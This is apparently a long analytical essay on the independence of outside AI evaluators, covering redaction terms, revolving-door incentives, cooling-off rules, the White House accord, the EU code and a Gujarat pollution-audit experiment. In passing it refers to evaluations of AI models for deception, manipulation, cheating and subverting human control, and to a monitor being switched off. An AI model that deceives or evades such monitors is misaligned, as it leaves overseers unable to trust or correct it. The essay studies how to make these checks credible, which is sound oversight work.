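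The terms were different for the assessment that ran from August to October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's statement of these rights mentions no veto. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms still required OpenAI's written approval before publication.

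Yet Anthropic removed far more under the new terms than it had under the veto. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This is most likely because METR had seen much more, and almost all of it was confidential information that Anthropic had the right to redact. The May review dealt mainly with a survey whose results Anthropic had already summarised in public, so there was little to remove.

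Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a leading company is speeding up its research. But the same rule would also let a developer remove confidential evidence that made it look bad, and outsiders can't check which kind of information is missing. METR can check, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Unlike readers of the *Frontier Risk Report*, readers of the November report therefore know roughly how much is missing and where.

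The missing evidence would be less of a problem if experts agreed on how to interpret it. METR says much of it had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to count money. Without such agreement, an evaluator's verdict is much less useful to someone who can't see what it is based on.

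### Do developers tolerate strictness, or do they need METR?

METR's dated list of its work shows that it kept its access to both Anthropic and OpenAI after it criticised them. The developers may not mind criticism, or they may resent it but have no other evaluator to ask.

Assume, for illustration, that a developer is equally likely to be tolerant or resentful. A tolerant one would invite a critical evaluator back 95% of the time. A resentful one would still invite it back 80% of the time if the evaluator were hard to replace, but only 20% of the time if it weren't. After one return invitation, the chance that the developer is tolerant is

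0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, if the evaluator is hard to replace, and

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%, if it is easy to replace.

METR is probably closer to the first case. Few organisations have its experience of testing whether models can do AI research, or its record of keeping secrets. That may be changing, because Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and is talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. If Anthropic still invites METR once it has good alternatives, the invitations will be better evidence that it tolerates unwelcome findings.

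Although METR criticized Anthropic's arguments, it agreed with Anthropic in its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026 that the risk in question was low or very low. METR may well have been right each time, but Anthropic has mostly had to tolerate criticism of its arguments rather than its conclusions. These reviews therefore don't show how a developer would treat an evaluator that called its model too dangerous to use. METR came closest to saying that in the November review, which is too recent to have affected many later invitations.

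A small penalty could also go unnoticed. Cowle and Rowe needed thousands of records to detect the penalty American audit offices faced for adverse opinions. METR has published only a few critical reviews, mostly of one company.

METR's published work from 2026 contains no documented case of a developer cutting off or narrowing METR's access in response to criticism, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A developer could give an evaluator less time, a less useful version of a model or a shorter list of questions, and describe each of these as a practical decision. It could also choose not to request another evaluation. Because of METR's confidentiality rules, a loss of access might never become public.

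Google's and Meta's reactions are harder to judge than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In the updates METR posted between the *Frontier Risk Report* in May and early November, all its work with named developers involved Anthropic or OpenAI. This doesn't mean Google and Meta were unhappy with the report, since METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows no earlier partnership evaluations of their models either.

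METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. Any of the four would find it harder to drop out unnoticed the second time, because their participation in the first round is public. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether a missing company had objected to a finding or had never agreed to take part again.

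## Does the prospect of a job at a developer soften evaluators?

METR kept its access to Anthropic and OpenAI after criticising both, but the people who write an evaluator's reports also have careers to think about. Developers and evaluators recruit from the same small pool of specialists, so a researcher at an organisation that refuses all fees could still hope to work for the developer whose model they are testing.

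Economists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of staff between assessors and the companies they assess, and they have two opposing views of its effect. The favours view is that assessors go easy on a company that might hire them, or spend their time making contacts instead of finding faults. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, quotes Barney Frank, a former American congressman, who thought that criticising a company and then hoping it would hire you "goes against what we know about human nature". The skills view is that employers want people who are good at the work, so an assessor who hopes for a job has a reason to work harder and be more exacting.

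### Analysts who joined the companies they rated

Since 2010, American law has required rating agencies to disclose when an analyst joins a company that the analyst helped to rate. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. They found that the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but not the ratings of other companies they covered, so the inflation was not just general leniency.

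Cornaggia and colleagues compared the ratings with market measures of each company's credit quality and found that the inflated ratings had become less informative. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that people apply to companies they already admire, because an analyst with a well-founded good opinion of a company should have rated it more accurately than others did.

Other professions show a similar pattern. Lourie (2014) found that equity analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, had become more optimistic about a company they covered if they later joined it, and more pessimistic about other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2017) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more generous to other firms nearby, where they might have hoped to work too.

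### Whom the investment banks hired

Investment banks put together mortgage securities and similar products and pay agencies to rate them. Kempf studied rating analysts who moved to these banks. She linked the careers of 245 analysts at Moody's to 24,406 ratings of products issued between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27 per cent went on to a prestigious investment bank, and 13 per cent to one whose deals they had personally rated.

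She judged accuracy by how far Moody's later had to correct an analyst's ratings. A separate team made these corrections, so analysts couldn't protect their own record. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average, or better than roughly five colleagues in six, was 78 per cent more likely to get a job at one of these banks. The chance in a given period rose by 5.5 percentage points, from about 7 per cent to between 12 and 13 per cent.

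Because talented analysts might do accurate work whether or not a bank is hiring, Kempf compared analysts with themselves at times when their chance of a bank job was higher or lower. One test used sudden changes in the banks' demand for staff, and the other used departures of analysts who had started in the same year but rated different securities. In both tests, accuracy improved by about 40 per cent when the chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation.

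Kempf (2017), in an earlier draft of *The Job Rating Game*, explains the effect with a short model. An analyst's observed accuracy is

y = αe + ε

where α is ability, e is effort and ε is luck. The bank can't observe ability directly, so it hires anyone whose accuracy passes a certain standard. The analyst then chooses the effort at which

C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔEU

The left side is how much worse off a little more effort makes the analyst. On the right, p′(e) is how much that effort raises the chance of a job, and ΔEU is how much better off the job would make the analyst. Extra effort raises the chance most when the analyst has about an even chance of getting the job, and little when the job is out of reach or almost certain. The average chance at Moody's was far below a half, so more hiring by banks should have made analysts work harder.

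Kempf also found that optimism about a particular bank's deal made that bank more likely to hire the analyst, although general optimism didn't help an analyst find a job. Even then, banks gave more weight to accuracy than to optimism. Analysts were also almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they weren't rating as one whose products they were, so most had more to gain from being accurate than from pleasing one bank.

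Kempf measured each analyst against colleagues who rated similar products at the same time, and ratings of these products failed badly in the financial crisis. Since even the most accurate analyst at a lax agency may still be lax, her results are good evidence about which analysts banks preferred, but weaker evidence that the revolving door did no harm to the agency as a whole.

### Lawyers who left the securities regulator

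deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 37 had left for other kinds of employer, and the rest, about 31 per cent, had joined private law firms.

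deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who moved to law firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been tougher than others, whereas we would expect weaker cases from them if they did favours for future employers. They had been tougher on all three of the study's measures, which were the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally. Damages were 28 per cent higher for lawyers who joined a firm about three-quarters of the way up the study's scale of specialisation than for those who joined a middling firm. Criminal proceedings were 6.8 per cent more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4 per cent more likely.

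The published version, *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), also reports some signs of favours among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defending law firms employed more former SEC lawyers. A law firm may value a former official for their contacts as well as their skills.

The study covers only cases that the SEC decided to bring, but a lawyer who wanted to do a company a favour could drop the investigation before then. In the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any case reached court. POGO's *Revolving Regulators* adds that the SEC's inspector general identified cases in which the revolving door seemed to have helped stave off enforcement, including those involving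 the bank Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme.

deHaan and colleagues tried to check for this indirectly. They reasoned that SEC lawyers can't easily drop a case that is all over the news, so favours in such cases would have to take the form of milder charges. They found no difference between cases with more and less publicity. That is mildly reassuring, but it can't reveal investigations that nobody outside the SEC ever heard about.

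### Why the studies disagree

Kempf (2017) noticed that studies tend to find favours when they look only at people who had assessed their future employer, and better work when they include people who hadn't.

| Who moved | Where they went | Had they assessed the new employer? | Work before the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating analysts | Companies they rated | Yes | Too favourable to the new employer |
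| Equity analysts | Companies they covered | Yes | Too favourable to the new employer |
| Patent examiners | Firms applying for patents | Yes | More patents for the new employer |
| Moody's analysts | Investment banks | Usually not in the previous year | More accurate overall, with some favours to particular banks |
| SEC lawyers | Law firms | No, though many of these firms defended the accused | Tougher overall, with some signs of favours |

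The pattern makes sense because the two employers are affected differently. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC loses nothing when an SEC lawyer is hard on somebody, and it learns that the lawyer is formidable. A company that has just received a bad rating is harmed by the analyst's rigour. One person can face both incentives at once, as the analysts Kempf studied did, and be rigorous with most companies but gentle with the one they hope to join.

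### What an evaluator's staff could gain

AI evaluators are more like the people in the top rows of the table than like SEC lawyers. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a METR researcher who left for a large American developer would probably join one that METR had assessed. But the researcher may never have worked on that developer's models, because METR restricts each project to a few people.

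Softening a report can help or hurt a researcher's job prospects, depending on whether other developers can detect it. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of an offer from each of four developers, and softening a report on one of them raises the chance of an offer from that developer to 14%. If the other three can see that the report is weak, they think less of the researcher, and the chance of an offer from each falls to 8%. The expected number of offers then falls from 0.40 to 0.38. If the other three can't tell, the expected number rises to 0.44.

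At Moody's, later corrections to an analyst's ratings exposed poor work. Nothing comparable exists for AI evaluations, and only the developer that received the favour saw the draft. Frenkel's double reputation applies here too, but to a person instead of an organisation. An evaluator could reduce the career benefit of favours by publishing enough about its methods for other developers' specialists to recognise careful work.

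A developer may also want to hire the researcher who criticized it most harshly. Its safety team needs people who can find faults before release, and a researcher who found one that the team had missed has shown they can do that work well. The developer benefits fully from a severe report made in private, so a researcher who hopes for a job there has little reason to soften it, but may be less keen to push for the same wording in public.

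Another reason for developers to hire evaluators is that someone who has tested several companies' unreleased models knows things about each that its competitors would like to know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that its confidentiality measures also reduce the threat from insiders by limiting who knows what. A developer that saw evaluators leave for its rivals might stop granting access, so limits on job moves could improve an evaluator's reputation with clients as well as with the public.

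### Moves between developers and evaluators

Two researchers moved from developers to METR in 2026. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August and announced in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he would join METR to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research. International Business Times reported both departures in *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026), and METR now lists both men among its technical staff.

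METR also recruits elsewhere. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR mentions researchers from leading doctoral programmes, contractors who became full-time employees and the founder of a nonprofit.

People who come from a developer bring knowledge that METR would struggle to get otherwise, such as how a safety team makes decisions when a release is near. They may also bring loyalties, friendships or grievances. The closest evidence on whether these affect their judgement comes from deHaan and colleagues, who compared SEC lawyers who had previously worked at private law firms with those who hadn't. They found no systematic difference in toughness, though they had only 195 observations.

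Benton's public statement raises a different question about impartiality. He wrote that the companies will soon be exposing everyone to unprecedented risks, and that competition pushes all of them to invest too little in safety. A developer might complain that he has already made up his mind, while some of the public will trust him more because he gave up a job at Anthropic. Since his opinions are on record, readers of any report he signs can take them into account, which they can't do with a researcher's unspoken hope of a job.

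Moves from evaluators to developers are harder to track. A staff page lists who works at an organisation now, but not who left or where they went. To repeat Kempf's study, researchers would need the names of the people behind each evaluation, their later employers and some measure of each evaluation's quality. Government institutes could publish the first two for their own staff without revealing anything about a developer's models.

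Such moves can leave the public less informed even if nobody softens a report. *When Public Information Goes Private* (2025) tracked equity analysts who stopped publishing research and went to work for investment funds. The funds tended to hire the more accurate analysts. After those analysts left, share prices reflected information about the companies less well, especially for companies that were complex or had few other analysts. Frontier AI models are also very complex, and few outsiders examine them.

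### Shares and recusal

A researcher who leaves a developer to join an evaluator may still own shares in the developer. If the shares are worth $3 million and a severe report would lower their value by 2%, publishing it would cost the researcher $60,000. That loss would be certain and immediate, unlike the loss of a possible future job offer. The evaluator can't prevent this conflict of interest by refusing developers' money, because the shares belong to its employee.

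Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in the relevant report. Disclosure keeps a scarce expert whom recusal would remove along with the conflict, but it leaves readers to guess how much the conflict mattered.

Apollo's published rule doesn't mention shares in a competitor. An evaluator who owns shares in one developer could gain by being too harsh on another. A rule covering shares in every frontier developer would close this gap, but it would also bar anyone who holds them from all evaluations until they sold, which can be hard if the company is private.

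Recusal does little harm when an evaluator has plenty of staff. If ten people can run a test and two own shares in the developer, eight are left. But if only two people understand a particular danger, recusing one leaves nobody to check the other's work. An evaluator in that position could let the shareholder advise on methods but not help judge the results, or it could require staff to sell their shares as a condition of employment. Requiring a sale costs the evaluator nothing directly, but some candidates will turn down the job if they expect the shares to rise.

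### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period requires people to wait before they move between an assessor and a company it assesses. Brundage and colleagues recommend such periods in both directions for AI auditors, along with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. A one-year rule keeping people who come from developers away from their former employer's models would have kept anyone who left Anthropic in August 2026 off METR's reviews of the company that October and November.

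The burden of these rules depends on how broad they are. Suppose the field has 300 evaluators and four developers, and 20 people a year move in each direction.

| One-year rule | Effect each year |
|---|---|
| Newcomers may not assess their former employer | 20 people stay off a quarter of the work, equal to 5 full-time evaluators |
| Leavers may not join a developer they assessed in the past year, and each evaluator works on one developer | About 5 people have to wait, if leavers choose among the four at random |
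| The same rule, but every evaluator works on all four | All 20 have to wait |
| Leavers may not join any developer | All 20 have to wait |

The rule for newcomers wastes few hours, because they can work on the other three developers in the meantime. Its main drawback is lost knowledge, since it keeps them away from the company whose systems they understand best. They could still teach colleagues what to ask for, as long as they respected their duty of confidentiality to that company.

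Kempf favours narrow rules over broad ones for analysts who leave. Barring analysts only from companies they recently rated removes the strongest temptation, and they can still impress other employers. Barring them from all banks would also remove the reason to work harder. If every AI evaluator works on every developer, however, the narrow rule bars them from all developers, as the table shows. An organisation could prevent this by assigning each person to one or two developers, but its staff would then find it harder to compare companies and notice when one lags behind.

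If the evaluator paid departing staff during the wait, at $400,000 each, 20 people would cost $8 million a year. If it didn't, some researchers would skip evaluation and go straight to a developer. deHaan and colleagues likewise argue that the SEC would probably have to pay higher wages or have more trouble attracting the best lawyers if those lawyers couldn't leave for private firms.

Rules meant to protect independence can also drive experts away from public work. A Cato Institute brief describes reforms in the early 2000s that separated investment banks' share research from their deal-making. Before the reforms, 24.1 per cent of the star analysts who left these banks went to hedge funds and other private investors, where the public no longer saw their research. That figure rose to 31.1 per cent after the reforms. The reforms changed much more than the rules on job moves, so the figures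 don't isolate the effect of a cooling-off period.

A short waiting period may also achieve less than it seems to. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he couldn't appear before the SEC for its clients for one year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. A similar rule would stop a former evaluator from negotiating with old colleagues on a developer's behalf, but not from telling the developer how those colleagues work and which tests they often skip.

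American auditors face a rule that penalises the company as well. Lourie notes in *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposes a one-year cooling-off period on auditors. If an auditor becomes a client's chief executive or a top finance officer before the year is up, the audit firm can't audit that client. A listed company has a good reason to wait, because finding another auditor is expensive. Copying this rule for AI evaluators could backfire while evaluation remains voluntary, because a developer could get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring one of the evaluator's staff.

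## Do the new audit requirements reward rigour or cooperation?

For most of the field's history, developers could go without outside assessment, but that began to change in 2026. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors by the end of the year, Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the European Union expects developers of the most capable models to have outsiders evaluate those models. Evaluators will get more work, but the rules reward rigour only if developers can't give that work to whoever is easiest to deal with.

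### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks for:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use.
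2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from everyone involved, including the external auditor.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

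On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

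The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to finalise the standards for the controls those auditors will check. Because the standards are internal, a company could satisfy even a strict auditor by setting itself easy targets. For example, it could promise to investigate half the alarms from its monitoring system within a week. A careful auditor could confirm that it does so without anyone having judged whether half is enough.

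The accord also sends the auditor's report to the company's board, not to the public. Directors answer for what goes wrong, so they have good reason to want to hear bad news privately. An auditor that criticised the company severely to the board but said nothing publicly would suit them well. The accord can therefore reward both rigour and discretion, but it doesn't reward an auditor for telling the public what it found.

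### Europe and Illinois

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says more about outside evaluators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

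Under that chapter, a developer must appoint qualified independent evaluators in addition to running its own tests. To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the danger and in testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. Security and confidentiality are also among the qualities developers look for in an assessor. In return, the developer must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test data without permission.

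The developer still picks the evaluator, but it must explain its choice to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It also sends the AI Office any available reports from its evaluators. A developer that hired an obviously weak evaluator would have to defend the decision to officials who could later investigate the developer. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

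Under the code, a developer needs no outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. The second exception matters most while the field is small, because a developer is then more likely to find no qualified evaluator.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the law Illinois signed that July as the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Unlike the White House accord, which companies can leave, the law is binding on the developers it covers.

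The Illinois audits start in 2028, so the auditors that companies hire under the accord will have about a year's head start. By then, each auditor will know its client's systems, and the client will know how the auditor behaves when it finds something wrong. If the auditor proves lenient, the company can keep it. The studies of financial auditing found that outsiders are less likely to notice this than any other form of opinion shopping.

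### The terms OpenAI offered

The accord leaves most details to the contract between each company and its auditor. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has presented a set of pilot assessments as fulfilling its commitments, and finds the claim plausible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

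Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises, starting in early December 2026. Transluce's staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They will have access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and to raw chains of thought and records of earlier training runs.

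OpenAI has to approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment and workspace.

Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce also isn't allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, even if one turns out to be more deceptive than any model on sale. The board committee responsible for safety at the OpenAI Foundation will get the unredacted findings.

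The agreement does let Transluce report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Outsiders rarely learn about refused requests. Apollo Research has won a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. For example, if an engineer mentioned that the team had switched off a monitor for a week and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, Apollo might have to either find a record of this or report only that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something an employee had said.

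| | White House accord | EU code | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Contract |
| Who chooses the assessor | The company | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays | Left open | Left open | OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace, with no fee |
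| Test of independence | The word "independent", without a definition | Independent, with expertise, security and confidentiality | Screening for conflicts, plus Transluce's own policy |
| Who receives the report | A board committee | The AI Office | The board committee in full, the public with redactions |
| Penalty | None | Fines if the developer breaks the AI Act | None announced |

These terms fall short of what OpenAI had promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details. That gives Transluce a reason to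 stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes its first report, even though it takes no payment for the pilot.

Goodfire's role is different. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that its client has tried to buy could receive another offer, and the accord doesn't specify whether that matters.

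### Anthropic's assessors and the new entrants

Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. In October, Anthropic set out its own test of independence, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the consulting firm's work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic will pay Accenture but, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), would prefer pooled or government funding.

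Accenture would depend little on Anthropic's money. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty is a much smaller business, and the people who write the reports may care more about their unit's largest client than about the firm's total income. In China, companies that were important to an audit firm's income more often got an unwelcome audit partner replaced. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting AI products in general.

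Other firms come from auditing and computer security. Schellman and A-LIGN already assess technology companies' security, and people from both have published articles about the accord. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), from the accounting firm EY, explains how the directors who will receive the auditors' reports can oversee AI more actively. EY has long audited the accounts of Google's parent company and of Meta. If either also hired EY under the accord, EY could lose an existing client by being strict.

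The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has joined with AIUC, which certifies AI agents, to offer an assessment in two parts. One is a SOC 2 examination, a common check on how a company protects its customers' data, and the other is quarterly technical testing of AI agents. This may be useful to a business buying an AI agent, but it isn't the same as testing whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon.

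### Who counts as an auditor?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a critical gap because it doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of assessors' work.

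Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from rules that kept out unaccredited rivals. A-LIGN has a similar interest. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to A-LIGN's Patrick Sullivan, argues that a credible audit market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. These interests don't make the criticism wrong, and Anthropic, which buys evaluations, concedes part of it by admitting there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

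How to define independence is a harder question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably fail the legal test of independence for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

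*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about dangerous AI. An evaluator with such ties might exaggerate risks rather than hide them.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that social ties haven't silenced it. But accounting rules bar a client's friends from auditing it even without proof that friendship changed an opinion, because outsiders usually can't tell what influenced a report.

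Applying the same test to AI now might remove the evaluators best able to find a hidden danger and keep those with the least relevant experience. The people who know most about testing frontier models tend to know each other because they have worked and studied together, while an accounting firm could easily find staff who had never met anyone at Anthropic. Desai accepts that accountants and similar professionals need help from technical evaluators, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

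Apollo's case shows that even her simpler example can be hard to apply. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on research into training models not to scheme, and its pilot will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. Apollo tested the earlier methods rather than merely approving them, so this isn't the same as auditing its own design, but it is still judging work close to its own. A rule against all such overlap would exclude an organisation that already understands the problem.

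### The case for leaving the choice open

Strict entry rules could also be premature. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A standard written in 2026 might require every auditor to run tests that soon stop being useful. If companies try different kinds of assessor first, regulators can see which kinds find real problems.

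There are also too few people to do the audits. OpenAI's pilot involves four assessors, and one of them, Apollo, is sending a team of six. If all six companies wanted four teams of that size, they would need 144 people, a large part of a field that employed a few hundred at the start of 2026. Desai adds that if assurance becomes too expensive, smaller developers will go without it.

But an open choice gets riskier as more firms enter. Suppose each evaluator has some chance of reporting a fault that a developer would rather hide, and that these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A developer that knows them all and picks the easiest evaluator then faces an average chance of

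a + (1 − a) ÷ (n + 1)

where n is the number of evaluators and a is the lowest chance that the entry rules allow.

| Evaluators to choose from | Entry rule | Chance that the easiest one reports the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50% |
| 4 | None | 20% |
| 10 | None | 9% |
| 4 of the 10 | Must report at least 60% of such faults | 68% |
| 4 of the 10 | Removes six at random | 20% |

Increasing the number of evaluators from four to ten halves the chance of an unwelcome finding, even though the average evaluator is as strict as before. A good entry rule raises the chance above its original level. Even a rule unrelated to rigour helps a little, because it gives the developer less choice, but it would also leave six evaluators unused when there is more work than people to do it. Real developers know only the evaluators they have worked with or heard about, so they would be less successful at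 avoiding unwelcome findings than these results suggest.

Qualifications and conflict rules probably fall between the last two rows of the table. They can exclude firms with no relevant skills, but an expert with no conflicts can still be timid. Requiring disclosure would burden the field less than excluding firms. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If the six companies required all their auditors to do the same, and to name who paid them, readers could compare assessments without anyone deciding who may perform them.

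### What changes for an evaluator

Under the accord, even a developer that expects bad results has to hire an evaluator or visibly break its promise. This gives strict evaluators only limited help, because the theory of compulsory certification predicts that clients with something to hide will choose the most lenient approved certifier.

An evaluator can be firm with clients while demand for evaluations exceeds supply. If it has enough staff for three developers and a fourth is waiting, it can soon replace the income from a client it loses by publishing an adverse finding. It can also refuse a contract with poor publication rights. But accounting and consulting firms can hire and train people much faster than a nonprofit can, and once they do, the queue may disappear. The evaluator would then have to compete for clients again, and some of its rivals might accept worse terms.

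The accord also requires only one external auditor. OpenAI has four assessors, so it could drop any three and still comply. The mandate therefore doesn't protect a strict evaluator if the company already has a more agreeable one. OpenAI's public announcement may protect such an evaluator better, because people would notice if a named assessor was missing from the next round and could ask why. American companies have to disclose when they dismiss a financial auditor, but the accord's deadlines come with no such requirement.

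The new requirements change the evaluator's own liability least. The EU's fines apply to developers, and the accord has no penalties. American financial auditors who do careless work can be fined or barred from further audits. Neither the accord nor the EU code provides for this with AI evaluators, though a careless one may lose its reputation and perhaps face a claim from its client.

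## Does it help if the client neither chooses nor pays the auditor?

The White House accord and the EU code both let the company under assessment choose its assessor. Economists have tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the assessor, in an experiment on a very different business. It took place in Gujarat, in western India, where the most polluting factories must have an auditor measure what they release.

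Gujarat's High Court introduced these audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. An auditor visits a plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. A firm may audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the certificate of an auditor that files false reports. Even so, plants, auditors and officials all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, although doing the work properly cost about $800 at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

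### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. They randomly chose about half the plants in two industrial regions for the new scheme and left the rest to hire their own auditors. After removing plants that turned out not to need an audit, they had 233 in the scheme and 240 in the comparison group. The scheme ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and changed four things:

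1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when they would happen.
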